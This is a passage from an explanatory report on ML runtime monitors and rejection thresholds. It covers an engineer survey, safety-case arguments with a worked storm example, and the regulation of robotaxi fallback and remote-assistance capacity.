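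Chow's rule weighs errors against rejections, but it treats the penalty for a rejection, c, as fixed. When rejected inputs queue for review, c grows with the waiting time. A review that takes three minutes may carry a tenth of the penalty of an error, but one that comes a day late may be useless to a patient or a passenger. The best threshold therefore rejects fewer inputs as the queue grows, unless a wrong answer is so dangerous that the system should stop altogether.

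Handling rejected inputs in groups can be much cheaper than hiring more staff. If 3,000 rejections come from one dirty lens or one wrong setting, a technician may resolve them with a single correction. This requires the monitor to report why it rejected each input, or at least which inputs resemble one another. A score alone does not contain that information.

### What engineers report about safeguards

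Outside robotaxis and medicine, the best available source on current practice is a small survey of people who build or manage software with machine-learning components, reported in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, Reddit, mailing lists and respondents' own contacts. Of the 85 people who agreed to take part, 33 finished, and the researchers kept 30 of their responses. Seventeen respondents called themselves software engineers, 14 data scientists and 13 researchers. Many held more than one role, and three had never deployed a system.

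Each respondent chose up to five common problems with deployed models. Silent failure, where the model gives a wrong answer without any warning, received the most votes (19). Out-of-distribution data and lack of transparency received 17 each, and model uncertainty received 12. When asked how they find out that a model is not working, 19 respondents mentioned complaints and other feedback from users, 16 mentioned monitoring tools, and 7 mentioned system crashes.

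These answers suggest a need for runtime monitors, but they also show that practice is far from the research on rejection. When conditions change and a model misbehaves, 21 respondents would retrain it, 17 would raise an alert and 16 would collect more data about the problem. None of the reported answers involves passing doubtful inputs to a person. Respondents also rated "model uncertainty" and "out-of-distribution data" among the hardest terms to understand and explain to colleagues, which matters if those colleagues have to act on an alarm.

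Abdelkader and colleagues then showed the respondents an example of their own proposal, ML-On-Rails, which places several checks around a model, including one for unfamiliar inputs. It reports the outcome with the status codes that web servers use, so a rejection becomes an explicit message that the rest of the software can react to. Of the 30 respondents, 24 agreed that its OOD detection was effective, and 19 found its messages clear.

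That is an opinion about a design, and nobody measured how many errors the check caught or how many right answers it withheld. The check uses the maximum softmax probability, and respondents could not have discovered its weaknesses from one worked example. The example clearly influenced opinions. Support for input validation was 43% when the question was general and 70% after the demonstration, while support for error codes fell from 80% to 50%. The sample was not random, and even in a random sample of 30 people, a result of 80% would be compatible with a true figure between about 63% and 90%.

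### What a safety case has to show

Engineers of dangerous machines write a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence joined by a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. That environment is called the operational design domain, and for a car it might be certain city streets in any weather short of heavy snow. The safety claims do not hold outside the domain, so the system has to detect when it has left.

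Hodge and colleagues also distinguish inputs outside the domain from inputs inside it that the model has not learned to handle. A rare traffic sign may belong to the domain but appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. Training may also leave the model unable to recognise a sign that is well represented in the data. An OOD score has a fair chance of flagging the rare sign, but it may miss the well-represented one because that input looks familiar.

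The same distinction applies to corruption. If the domain includes rain, the designers promised that the system would handle rain-streaked images. Rejecting such an image may be the safest action at that moment, but frequent rejections in rain are evidence that the model does not meet its requirements. More training data could then be a better remedy than a stricter monitor.

Evidence about a monitor can support a safety claim only if it covers the monitor's behaviour in bad conditions as well as its average behaviour. The table continues the queue example with invented error rates.

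| Per 10,000 inputs | Clear weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before rejection | 150 | 2,500 |
| Wrong answers the monitor rejects | 120 | 1,500 |
| Wrong answers it misses | 30 | 1,000 |
| Right answers it rejects (false alarms) | 80 | 1,500 |
| Cases for review | 200 | 3,000 |
| Error rate on answered inputs | 0.3% | 14.3% |

The monitor misses 20% of errors in clear weather and 40% in the storm. That sounds like a doubling of the risk, but the number of missed errors rises more than thirtyfold, because the model is also making many more of them. The quantity that matters is

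P(wrong answer used) = P(model wrong) · P(monitor misses it, given that the model is wrong),

and a corruption can raise both factors together. Multiplying a clear-weather error rate by a clear-weather miss rate would give 0.3% and badly understate the danger in the storm.

For this reason, a safety case needs to show how independent the monitor is of the model. A score computed from softmax probabilities comes from the same network whose mistakes it is meant to catch. In the EEG experiment, such a score missed most of the errors on altered recordings. A separate monitoring network with its own training data is more likely to fail at different times from the model, but it is still not fully independent if both networks receive images from the same fogged camera.

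Hodge and colleagues call for testing to be independent too, with separate datasets for building and for verifying a model, and testers from outside the development team. The same precautions make sense for the monitor and its threshold, because a team that chooses the threshold on its test set will report fewer missed errors than operators later see.

False alarms need separate evidence because they use up the fallback's capacity. In the storm, the model is right on half of the 3,000 cases waiting for a reviewer. If each of these false alarms made a car stop in traffic, they would be a hazard as well as an expense.

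Hodge and colleagues also expect a plan for alerts, made before deployment, that specifies the immediate action, how to assess an alert's consequences and how to correct the cause. For a vehicle, the immediate action is usually to reach a safe state, and companies do this differently. In the letters to Senator Markey, Motional describes a car that makes a controlled stop and asks for advice. If remote staff cannot resolve the situation, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone out. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

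Stopping is safe only where a stationary vehicle does little harm. One car waiting at a dark intersection may be a nuisance, but dozens can block an ambulance's route. A safety case that examines only one car will miss this risk. A safety case also has to show that enough people can respond when many cars stop at once, and what the cars will do if nobody responds.

The safety case should also include the monitor's record after deployment. Hodge and colleagues want the system to log any violation of its requirements, because conditions change and a safety case can become invalid. Such logs can also show what a system has learned to handle. At Motional, for example, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, after engineers had improved how the cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. These are shares of all remote interactions, so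 they don't show whether the cars now ask for help less often.

### Rules about the fallback

US regulators have so far reacted mainly to the consequences of stopped vehicles. A 2024 California law, AB 1777, required robotaxi companies to staff a phone line by July 1, 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) quotes a San Francisco supervisor who contrasted this limit with the wait of about 50 minutes during the power cut. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas introduced new requirements for licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked emergency crews.

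These requirements cover the fallback, not the accuracy of the monitor. A company could answer every call within 30 seconds even if its cars stop far too often or too rarely. California collects one relevant number, the count of stops lasting two minutes or more. But Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports and released the December figures as an exception, so the city does not know where the cars stopped or for how long.

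San Francisco has asked the state to go further and require companies to write emergency plans, test them in exercises with local agencies, share data on stops and update the plans as their fleets grow. Its filing cites an earlier emergency, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo replied to the Commission that the current rulemaking did not need to address any safety or reliability issue from the power cut, because the company had already made improvements. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

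The disagreement is about scale as much as technology. A small team can easily handle confirmation checks for a few hundred cars, but may be overwhelmed by checks for thousands. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities and that its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for.
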